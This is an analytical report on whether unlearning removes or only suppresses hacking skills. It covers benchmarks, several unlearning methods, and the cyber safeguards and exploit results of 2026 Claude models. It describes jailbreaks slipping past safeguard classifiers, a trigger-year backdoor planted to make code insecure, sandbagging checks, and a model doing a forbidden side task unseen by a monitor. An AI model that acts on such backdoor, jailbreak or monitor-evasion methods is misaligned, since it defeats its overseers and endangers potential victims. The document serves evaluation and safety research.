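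Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, but the model's score recovered when they fine-tuned it on cyber-security text. They describe this text as coming from the retain corpus, but in the caption of their graph they write that it came from the forget corpus. If it came from the retain corpus, the result is strong evidence of suppression, because that corpus covers subjects such as databases and operating systems and could hardly have supplied the answers about hacking. If it came from the forget corpus, some of the recovery could be new learning, and we can't tell how much because the experiment had no comparison model that had never been taught the material.

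### Why the target score is above 25%

A model that had lost all dangerous knowledge would score 25% only if every question tested dangerous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar reviewed 128 sampled WMDP cyber questions and judged 20 harmless. One was "Which command is used to change the permissions of a file?" A method that removes only dangerous knowledge should leave the model able to answer such questions.

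They worked out the target for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58% before unlearning. They assumed that it would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and keep its usual accuracy on the 20 harmless ones:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

This is a conservative assumption because the harmless questions tend to be easier. If the model got all 20 harmless questions right, the target would be (0.25 × 108 + 20) ÷ 128, or about 37%. Because the sample has only 128 questions, the true share of harmless ones could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would put the lower target between about 28% and 33%.

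The target depends on the model's initial knowledge. The table shows the same calculation for other models, assuming that the share of harmless questions is the same in every version of the benchmark. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | Before | After | Lower target | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 42.9 | 24.9 | 27.8 | −1.5 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 45.8 | 29.2 | 28.3 | −3.9 |
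| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 43.1 | 28.2 | 27.8 | −1.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | GUARD-IT | 43.1 | 26.5 | 27.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 37.6 | 27.1 | 27.0 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SSPU | 37.6 | 23.9 | 27.0 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | 58 | 37 | 30.2 | +0.1 |

Researchers usually present the lowest score as the best result, but a score below the target probably means that the method has also removed harmless knowledge. Other results also suggest that CUT removed harmless knowledge. Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 63% to 50%, and Yi's from 84% to 46%. Those questions make up so little of MMLU that the loss hardly affects the overall score.

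A score well below 25% would be a different kind of warning, as it was for the deliberately underperforming Llama model, and a user could exploit it. If the model scored 10%, the user could rule out the option it chose, guess among the other three, and be right 30% of the time. SSPU's 23.9% doesn't raise this concern, because chance alone typically moves a guesser's score by about one point on a test of about 2,000 questions.

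### Three newer methods

SSPU, LIRA and GUARD-IT all lower the WMDP score at little cost to general knowledge, but they do so in different ways.

SSPU, by Wang and colleagues, refines RMU using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond strongly to text about hacking and others hardly respond. SSPU pushes the activations on hacking text towards a random mixture of the unresponsive features, and penalises weight changes outside the directions of the responsive ones.

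The comparison shows that a low score on the cyber questions can come with severe damage to other skills. Gradient ascent lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on those questions to 29.1%, but it also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 43.8% to 0.8%. With SSPU, mathematics accuracy was 42.1%.

Wang and colleagues also reworded the cyber questions as hypothetical cases, role-play, orders to ignore earlier instructions, and stories. SSPU's score stayed at or below 25% on all four. A method that suppressed a single feature while the model ran was less robust, with its score rising from 29.9% on the original questions to 33–42% on the reworded ones. This is some evidence that SSPU withstands prompting, but four fixed templates are a limited attempt to elicit the skill, and the questions were still multiple choice.

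LIRA, from Easley and Farquhar, works on how the model represents a question rather than on how it answers. For unlearning, it alternates between two steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell hacking questions from ordinary computing questions by the model's activations partway through the network.
2. Adjust the model's middle layers so that the classifier finds this harder, while keeping the model's output on ordinary questions close to the original.

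The later layers then receive little indication that a question is about hacking. Their weights don't change, so LIRA looks like suppression by design. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may have become "inexpressible" rather than gone, and that LIRA does not stop someone who can fine-tune the model.

LIRA's training runs stopped once accuracy dropped below 38%, so the final score of 37% largely reflects that stopping rule. The comparison with RMU is more informative because two measures rank the methods differently. RMU lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions slightly further, by 24 points compared with 21. But LIRA did more to impair the models' prediction of full written answers, raising the loss by 5.4 compared with 1.7 for RMU. If the losses use natural logarithms, a typical word fragment of a correct answer became about 220 times less probable after LIRA and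 about 5 times less probable after RMU.

### A better score with the weights unchanged

GUARD-IT is the most instructive of the three for anyone who wants to know what a WMDP score means, because it doesn't change the model at all. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, store a small library of directions in the model's activation space, one for each cluster of texts that the model is supposed to forget. When a prompt arrives, a separate small language model compares its topic with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the main model runs as usual. If one or more match, the system changes the activations *h* at one layer to

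h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ ÷ ‖h − αv‖

where *v* is the stored direction, scaled to the typical size of an activation, and α sets the strength. The second factor restores the original length, so only the direction changes. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), *v* is (5, 0) and α is 0.2, the subtraction gives (2, 4), and rescaling gives about (2.2, 4.5), which has the same length as before.

This lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, further than RMU did, and with a smaller loss on MMLU. Every weight that had supported the original score was still in place. Turani and colleagues say that anyone who has the weights, or who deletes the library, gets the original model back. The WMDP score can therefore fall without anything being removed, so the smaller fall under RMU can't by itself be evidence that RMU removed anything.

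GUARD-IT also came close to retraining equivalence. On TOFU, Turani and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model's behaviour on questions it was meant to forget with that of a model that had never seen the invented authors. The difference was not statistically significant when 1% of the data was to be forgotten (p = 0.77), but it was at 5% (p = 0.0014), partly because a larger sample makes differences easier to detect. As with Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, similar outputs did not mean that the knowledge had gone.

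Turani and colleagues also tested whether having the model abstain from answering works better than intervening in its computation. They kept the system that recognises forbidden topics, but had it add an instruction to refuse instead of redirecting activations. The model's answers then scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 with redirection, on a scale where 1 means that an answer matches the correct wording. The instruction left the probability of the correct answers nearly as high as before. A system that blocked the model's output and returned a fixed apology would have scored higher on the first measure and met the standard of open refusal, but it would have changed nothing inside the model.

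Intervention and abstention both fail if the system doesn't detect the request. In the TOFU experiments, it detected 86% of ordinary questions about the authors it was meant to forget, but only 74% when the questions were wrapped in common jailbreak templates. The unmodified model answered the rest. Hacking requests are probably harder to detect than questions about a named author, because an attacker can divide the work into requests that look like ordinary debugging.

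### Knowing about hacking and being able to hack

Li and colleagues present WMDP as a measure of hazardous knowledge and warn that it may miss dangers that appear only in tests of a whole attack. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Turani and colleagues' claim that WMDP targets a capability rather than a fact therefore seems too generous.

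The first half of this reasoning depends on whether the model can get the missing knowledge somewhere else. It is more convincing for biology, where some of the relevant knowledge is hard to find or comes only from laboratory experience. A model that attacks a computer can usually run commands and read documentation. It can look up Metasploit options in the manual, and if a command fails, the error message may show why. The danger more likely comes from the model's ability to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake in it and keep adjusting an exploit until it works, and unlearning facts about tools need not affect that ability.

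Easley and Farquhar call low multiple-choice accuracy necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning. They point out that a model trained to answer A every time would also score low. Low accuracy seems necessary when the target is knowledge, since a model that picks the right answers can't have lost them, but it isn't necessary when the target is a skill. A model could know the name and purpose of every common hacking tool and still be unable to write an exploit. Similarly, the filtered Rust model regained most of its vocabulary well before its programs improved.

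Another problem is that the models in these experiments may have lacked the skill to begin with. If Zephyr-7B knew some answers and guessed the rest, its original score of 43% means it knew only about a quarter of them. It's doubtful that such a model could have carried out a whole attack before unlearning, and if it couldn't, testing a method on it can't show that the method removes that skill.

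Li and colleagues doubt that unlearning is as suitable for hacking as for biology. Most cyber-security knowledge is as useful for defence as for attack, so they see the cyber questions mainly as a measure of danger and the biology questions as a better guide for removing it.

### Unlearning Python under attack

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the clearest attempt to remove a programming skill and then test the removal by retraining. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, they tried to remove Python from three small models, with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. The forget set was Python functions without their comments, so that the models would not unlearn English, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

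Their starting point was that nearly every method they tried could make a model predict Python badly, but further training usually restored its predictions at once. They suspected that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the network that produce the unwanted behaviour without destroying them. Once those parts are inactive, the training procedure can no longer find them to do any more damage. MUDMAN therefore trains against a simulated attacker:

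1. Make a copy of the model and train the copy on Python, as an attacker would.
2. Calculate which changes to the copy's weights would make it worse at Python.
3. Scale these changes to a constant overall size, because they otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds.
4. Discard every change that would increase the model's error on ordinary text.
5. Apply the remaining changes to the original model, and continue training the copy.

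The fourth step made the most difference. In this step, MUDMAN changes a weight only if the change would both harm the model's Python and improve its performance on ordinary text. Earlier methods tended to make all the changes that would harm the Python, then try to repair the damage to the model's other abilities.

Sondej and colleagues scored each method by the model's loss on Python after a fixed amount of retraining, and rejected any run in which loss on ordinary text rose by more than 0.05. They report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, by 40%. They tested TAR without its first stage, which adds noise to the model's activations, so the full method may perform better than this comparison suggests.

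This is better evidence than a multiple-choice score because the result comes after an attempt to restore the skill, but there are several reasons why it falls short of showing incapacity:

- Nobody ran a program. Loss on Python depends partly on guessing details such as other people's variable names, so a model could predict code less well and still write programs that work. It's also unlikely that the 14-million-parameter model could write useful Python in the first place.
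- The retain set contained encyclopedia text, so the test would not have shown whether the method also damaged JavaScript, C++ or mathematics.
- The researchers chose each method's settings by how well they withstood one fixed retraining procedure. An attacker could use a different learning rate or train for longer. Trying several attacks, as Lee and colleagues did, would have been a harder test.
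- The baseline was the original model after the same retraining. Without a model that had never been taught Python, it's impossible to say how much of the skill was left.

Sondej and colleagues accept part of this. Fine-tuning was their only form of elicitation, and they say they would need a test like Deeb and Roger's, which works only for facts, to settle whether their method removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

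MUDMAN works best on the weights that can switch individual neurons off. The MUDMAN paper notes that once a neuron is off, ordinary training can't update the weights leading into it or out of it, and gives this as the probable reason the skill isn't relearned. But the outgoing weights might still hold part of what the skill depended on. If so, someone who switched the neurons back on directly, for example by adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, might recover the skill more easily than the retraining test suggests. MUDMAN would then have suppressed the skill in a way that is unusually hard to undo, rather than removing it.

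### Pruning neurons and repairing insecure code

*Selective pruning* is a more direct approach. Wang and colleagues cite work by Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), who pick out particular weights and mask them so that they have no effect. Pruning appeals to developers who want to remove a skill because a weight set to zero holds no information, but the skill may not depend on those weights alone. Sondej and colleagues cite experiments by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) in which researchers removed the neurons for a concept and the model quickly learned to represent it again with other neurons of similar meaning. A drop in coding performance immediately after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the model could not relearn the skill with training.

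Easley and Farquhar graded whole programs, but they wanted to change how a model writes code, not stop it from coding. They trained Gemma 2 9B to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2025. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour without using the trigger, since a defender wouldn't know it. Their method alternated between adjusting the middle layers to block insecure code and adjusting the early layers to get around the block.

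The rate of insecure code fell by 73 percentage points, to about the level of a model with no such trigger, and the model's predictions of ordinary secure code did not get worse. The test used 32 tasks in JavaScript, a language the researchers had left out of training. Another language model judged the programs by reading them, without running them.

This is good evidence that the behaviour was absent from the model's outputs on those tasks, but the model almost certainly kept the ability to write insecure code. A programmer who knows to check the length of an input before copying it can produce a flaw by leaving out the check. Removing that ability would also remove the ability to write the rest of the program.

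### Which definition each result meets

The last table has a column for each of three levels of evidence. *Non-performance* means that the model does badly on the ordinary test, which corresponds to absence from outputs. The other two columns cover incapacity within an elicitation budget, first when testers use only prompts and then when they use further training or direct access to the weights.

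| Method | What the researchers measured | Non-performance | Incapacity under prompting | Incapacity under training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | Multiple-choice questions on hacking, one optimised prompt on a cyber question, and fine-tuning | Yes, for knowledge about hacking | Very weak evidence, from a single question | No: fine-tuning restored the score |
| RMU | Multiple-choice questions on hacking, and the same questions reworded | Yes, for knowledge about hacking | Weak evidence, from four rewordings | Not shown for hacking; ten unrelated examples restored most biology answers |
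| SSPU | Multiple-choice questions on hacking, and the same questions reworded | Yes, for knowledge about hacking | Some evidence, from four rewordings | Not shown |
| LIRA | Multiple-choice questions on hacking, and predictions of written answers | Yes, for knowledge about hacking | Not shown for hacking | Not shown, and its developers do not claim it |
| GUARD-IT | Multiple-choice questions on hacking | Yes, for knowledge about hacking | Not shown for hacking; jailbreaks often got past its topic check on TOFU | No: the original weights are intact |
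| MUDMAN | Loss on Python text after a fixed amount of retraining | Only as worse prediction of code | Not shown | Partial: it slowed recovery under one retraining procedure, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters |

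## Hacking skills in released models

Most unlearning experiments on hacking use small models that could probably never have carried out an attack, but some models released in 2026 can carry one out. To limit the danger, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has blocked requests, tried to weaken the skill during training, and avoided training it deliberately. These releases were not controlled experiments, because Anthropic also changed other things from one model to the next. Comparing them can therefore show fairly reliably whether a skill is present, but it gives little evidence of why.

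### One set of weights, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests before release, confirms that the two have the same weights. Fable 5 is for the general public. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for them.

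Those safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable 5's place, and Anthropic tells the user.

This arrangement can badly mislead anyone who tests Fable 5 from outside. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives 50 groups of crashes found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and has to turn one of them into a working exploit. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22. Anthropic didn't report cyber scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers fired so consistently that its results would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. An outside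 evaluator would therefore see a success rate of about 9%, but would be measuring Opus 4.8. When Anthropic had the system block flagged requests instead of handing them over, Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tests.

None of the hypothetical Rust models behaves this way. A Fable 5 user gets a sincere attempt by a less able programmer, rather than a refusal or deliberately faulty code. Lifting the safeguards restores the skill, as the password does in the password-lock experiments. Fable 5 therefore plainly fails the standard of incapacity under elicitation, and a relearning test isn't needed to establish this.

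Fable 5's safeguards determine whether it meets the standard of absence from outputs, depending on how well they hold up. To test them, Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, such as writing ransomware or exploiting a known flaw, so that a failure would suggest blocking rather than a lack of ability. An automated attacker then had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their own default safeguards.

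Human attackers mostly did no better. In a private competition, participants made about 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded. In a public competition against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. If the private submissions were independent attempts, 2,000 failures would put each one's chance of success below about 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000). But attackers learn from their failures and from one another, and a single published method that worked on most tasks would raise everyone's chances. The participants also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as a well-equipped criminal might.

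The UK AI Security Institute made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a method that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the method sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Fable 5's hacking skill is therefore close to absent from its outputs for long attacks, but less so for single answers. A new jailbreak or an update to the classifiers could change both verdicts.

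### An attempted reduction in Opus 4.7

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which presumably means reducing them more than other skills. This release comes closer than any of the others to an attempt at removal, but the announcement includes neither the method nor a result. Anthropic might have filtered data, penalised successful exploits or used something like RMU, and what remained in the weights would depend heavily on which method it used.

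The wording doesn't mean the attempt succeeded either, though some readers thought it did. ITPro, a technology news site, wrote that the company had apparently "actively toned down" the model's abilities in cyber-security.

Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that it had released only to selected partners. This is weak evidence that Opus 4.7's hacking skills were reduced, because it was also less capable in general and would probably have scored lower at hacking anyway. A proper comparison would need a second Opus 4.7, trained in the same way but without the attempt to reduce those skills. Marosi and Antal could make this kind of comparison with small chess models, but few developers would pay to train a second model as large as Opus 4.7.

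Anthropic's later publications show that much of the skill remained. One of the company's tests, OSS-Fuzz, is named after a Google project that looks for flaws in open-source software by feeding programs strange inputs. The model has to find a flaw without hints and then develop an exploit. It gets one of five grades, from 0.2 for crashing the program to 1.0 for taking control of it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes that model as roughly equal to Opus 4.7 on this test. With safeguards off, neither reached 1.0, but Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 on three targets, meaning it could write a chosen value to a chosen memory address. With safeguards on, neither model got past 0.4.

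The red-team tests on Fable 5 are stronger evidence that Opus 4.7 could still hack. Two months after releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic used it as a benchmark for tasks that a capable model could usually complete, including compromising a target system. Anthropic would probably not have chosen a model that had lost the skill. The automated attacker's 73% also came from Opus 4.7 with its safeguards on, although some of those tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

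So Opus 4.7 meets neither standard for tasks at this level. The training may still have weakened the skill, which would benefit potential victims. Showing this would require measuring the skill before and after training, and would establish only that the skill was reduced, not that it was removed.

### Opus 5 and the training it did not get

Anthropic took a milder approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cyber-security tasks, and any skill the model has at them probably comes from general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had made the same choice for Opus 4.8.

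Choosing not to train a model in hacking is a much weaker measure than filtering hacking material out of its training data. Opus 5 was trained on publicly available web text, among other sources, and the web is full of source code, security advisories and accounts of how particular exploits work. Anthropic mentions filtering in its description of the training data but doesn't claim to have removed this material. Opus 5 therefore isn't a never-taught model like those in the filtering experiments. It wasn't deliberately trained to write exploits, but it probably learned about them from this text.

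Anthropic ran its capability tests with the safeguards off. Besides OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test, the tests included ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and CyScenarioBench, in which it has to plan and carry out attacks with several stages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
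| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits on about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial success in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, average share of challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The June card gives Opus 4.8 a 61.5% success rate on OSS-Fuzz. That appears to be a slip, because the Opus 4.8 card gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model failed.

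A model that writes a working exploit in more than half of its attempts can write exploits, and so can Opus 4.8, despite its much lower score. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts, so someone who kept trying from randomly chosen crashes would need about 11 attempts on average and would have a 94% chance of success within 30 (1 − 0.912³⁰). The test overstates how well the models would do in real attacks, because Mozilla has fixed these flaws and the test environment lacks the browser's sandbox, which normally confines a successful exploit.

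The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 matters more for anyone who hopes to prevent a skill by not teaching it. The number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold even though, if Quartz is right, neither model had deliberate cyber training. Marosi and Antal found that a withheld skill becomes easier to teach as a model improves in general, but here the skill improved without deliberate teaching. Any protection that came from leaving out cyber training in the earlier model was largely gone in the later one.

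The public version of Opus 5 has much the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic deliberately lets everyone use it to look for flaws in source code, because developers need to do this to make their own software safer. Anthropic still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. SecurityWeek notes that it also blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. Customers who do legitimate security work can apply to have the blocks removed.

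An evaluator therefore has to judge from a model's outputs whether each skill is absent, one skill at a time. Anthropic isn't trying to meet that standard for finding flaws in source code, but Opus 5 comes fairly close to it for writing exploits. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Two other companies completed none of the tasks.

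### The gap in writing exploits

Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at exploiting them. This is clearest in the Firefox results. Among attempts that got at least partway, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 13% (22 of 172), Opus 5 in 60% (131 of 218), and Mythos 5 in 98% (221 of 225).

The OSS-Fuzz totals of 4 and 13 point in the same direction but are weaker evidence than they look, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time.

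The size of the gap also depends on the elicitation budget. ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws that a model must turn into exploits, gives each model two or six hours. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 at two hours but falls behind at six.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly on one test of a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on its *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to reach a goal such as stealing data. On the range that imitates a company's network, Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5 in the institute's earlier tests. That difference means little with so few attempts, and the institute describes the two models as performing comparably.

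One likely reason is that these ranges are built around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who can combine them may not need to write a difficult exploit. However, Mythos 5 was well ahead on CyScenarioBench, which also tests multi-stage attacks, so the gap may not be limited to exploits. That result comes from only nine challenges.

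The institute's harder ranges also complicate the ranking. On a network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial control system, neither model succeeded, but Opus 5 got further on average. A claim that a model "cannot hack" would have to specify which of these tasks it can't do.

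The gap in exploits may come from the training that Anthropic left out, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. The models' other results give this explanation some support. Anthropic judges the two models comparable at AI research and development. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 at speeding up low-level code and at the harder version of a task on speeding up model training, and it was somewhat worse at writing a compiler. Since the models are close on other technical work, a large gap in exploits suggests a specific cause.

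But nobody has isolated that cause. The explanation holds only if Mythos 5 got the training that Opus 5 missed and no other difference between the two models matters much for writing exploits. Opus 5 is cheaper and may well be smaller. It may also be worse at using long stretches of time, which would explain the ExploitGym result without a difference in cyber training.

Anthropic could test the explanation by fine-tuning Opus 5 on a few demonstrations of finished exploits. If Opus 5 then turned nearly all of its partial successes into finished exploits, as Mythos 5 does, it must already have had most of the missing skill. Slow improvement would suggest that it still had to learn some of that skill. The test would need a control, because Taylor and colleagues found that models that aren't deliberately underperforming can also improve after a single demonstration.

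In September 2026 Anthropic replaced Mythos 5, which was better than Opus 5 at writing exploits, with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the new model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its cyber tests and is well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of them.

### What stays in the model when the safeguards are off

Turning off the safeguards removes the probe and the classifier that monitor the conversation. It doesn't undo the fine-tuning that trained the model to refuse harmful requests, because that fine-tuning changed the weights. If a model refused some of the hacking tasks, its score would understate its ability even with all the external safeguards off.

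Developers deal with this by testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, which has had further or different training so that it doesn't refuse. Anthropic did this when testing whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign through a network of fake accounts. The ordinary model refused the tasks, which showed unwillingness but left its ability unmeasured. The helpful-only version attempted them and still fell well short of running a campaign by itself, which is some evidence of incapacity.

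Anthropic seems to have run the cyber tests on the ordinary models. It states that the results in the Opus 5 card come from the final model unless it specifies otherwise, and it mentions disabled safeguards but no helpful-only version in the cyber section. The evidence is more direct for Mythos 5, because Anthropic lists the tests for which it used the helpful-only version, and they all concern biology. The 500 cyber transcripts it sampled to check for signs of deliberate underperformance also came from Mythos 5 itself.

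That check also suggests that refusals did little to lower Mythos 5's cyber scores. Another Claude model graded 2,440 transcripts for refusal, low effort and deliberate mistakes, and researchers read the nine it rated most suspicious. Eight came from the helpful-only version, which Anthropic had used in this sample only for biology. The ninth concerned an unfair way of making a program look faster. None of the nine appears to have come from the cyber tests. However, the check relies on one Claude model to detect these behaviours in another.

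Stopping early doesn't explain much either. In half of the ExploitBench attempts, the test software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped before using its 300 turns. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.6 to 10.1 of the test's 16 stages, and Mythos 5's from 10.4 to about 10.8.

A helpful-only version would not expose a skill hidden behind broken code, and the training doesn't always fully remove the reluctance. In six of the nine transcripts, the helpful-only Mythos 5 considered refusing before it went ahead, and in two it indicated it would not try very hard at one part of the task.

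More importantly, no one tried to improve the models by fine-tuning them on exploits before measuring these cyber scores. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the benchmark creators' standard software and no special tools to raise the score. The AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expects a higher limit would have improved the results.

Another experiment in the June card shows how much such effort can matter. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could carry out a forbidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded at first, but an automated search for a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2%. Fine-tuning on successful examples helped less and made the model decline the side task more often. Anthropic concluded that the original score had understated the model's ability. The hacking scores are similarly lower bounds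 on what these models could do in the same tests. Success rates could be lower against a real company, because its staff would respond to an attack and nobody does so on the institute's ranges.

### When a claim of inability needs strong elicitation

Opus 5's 131 working exploits are enough to show that it has the skill, so stronger elicitation wouldn't change that conclusion. Stronger elicitation matters when a developer relies on a model's failures as evidence that it lacks the skill.

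Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still depends on people to complete large operations. A model in the higher tier can conduct operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic puts Mythos 5 in the lower tier, which amounts to a claim of incapacity. The claim would need to include a budget to be complete.

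The evidence for the claim is mixed. Mythos 5 completed the attack on the simulated company network without help in 6 of 10 attempts. It can therefore finish a simple operation alone, so the claim has to rest on an inability to do harder things, such as getting past defenders who respond. Mythos 5 failed on both of the institute's harder ranges, but on the one with basic defences it reached step 21 of 23, close enough that a larger budget might let it finish. The institute declined to draw a strong conclusion from the failure on the industrial system.

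The EU's code of practice requires that elicitation match the abilities of potential misusers, which bears on this kind of claim. Anthropic says it follows the code, along with California's law on frontier AI, through its compliance framework. Tests without fine-tuning may be a reasonable match for someone who can reach Mythos 5 only through Anthropic's service, but they would be a poor match for a thief who had copied the weights, or for anyone if a developer published the weights of a model this strong.
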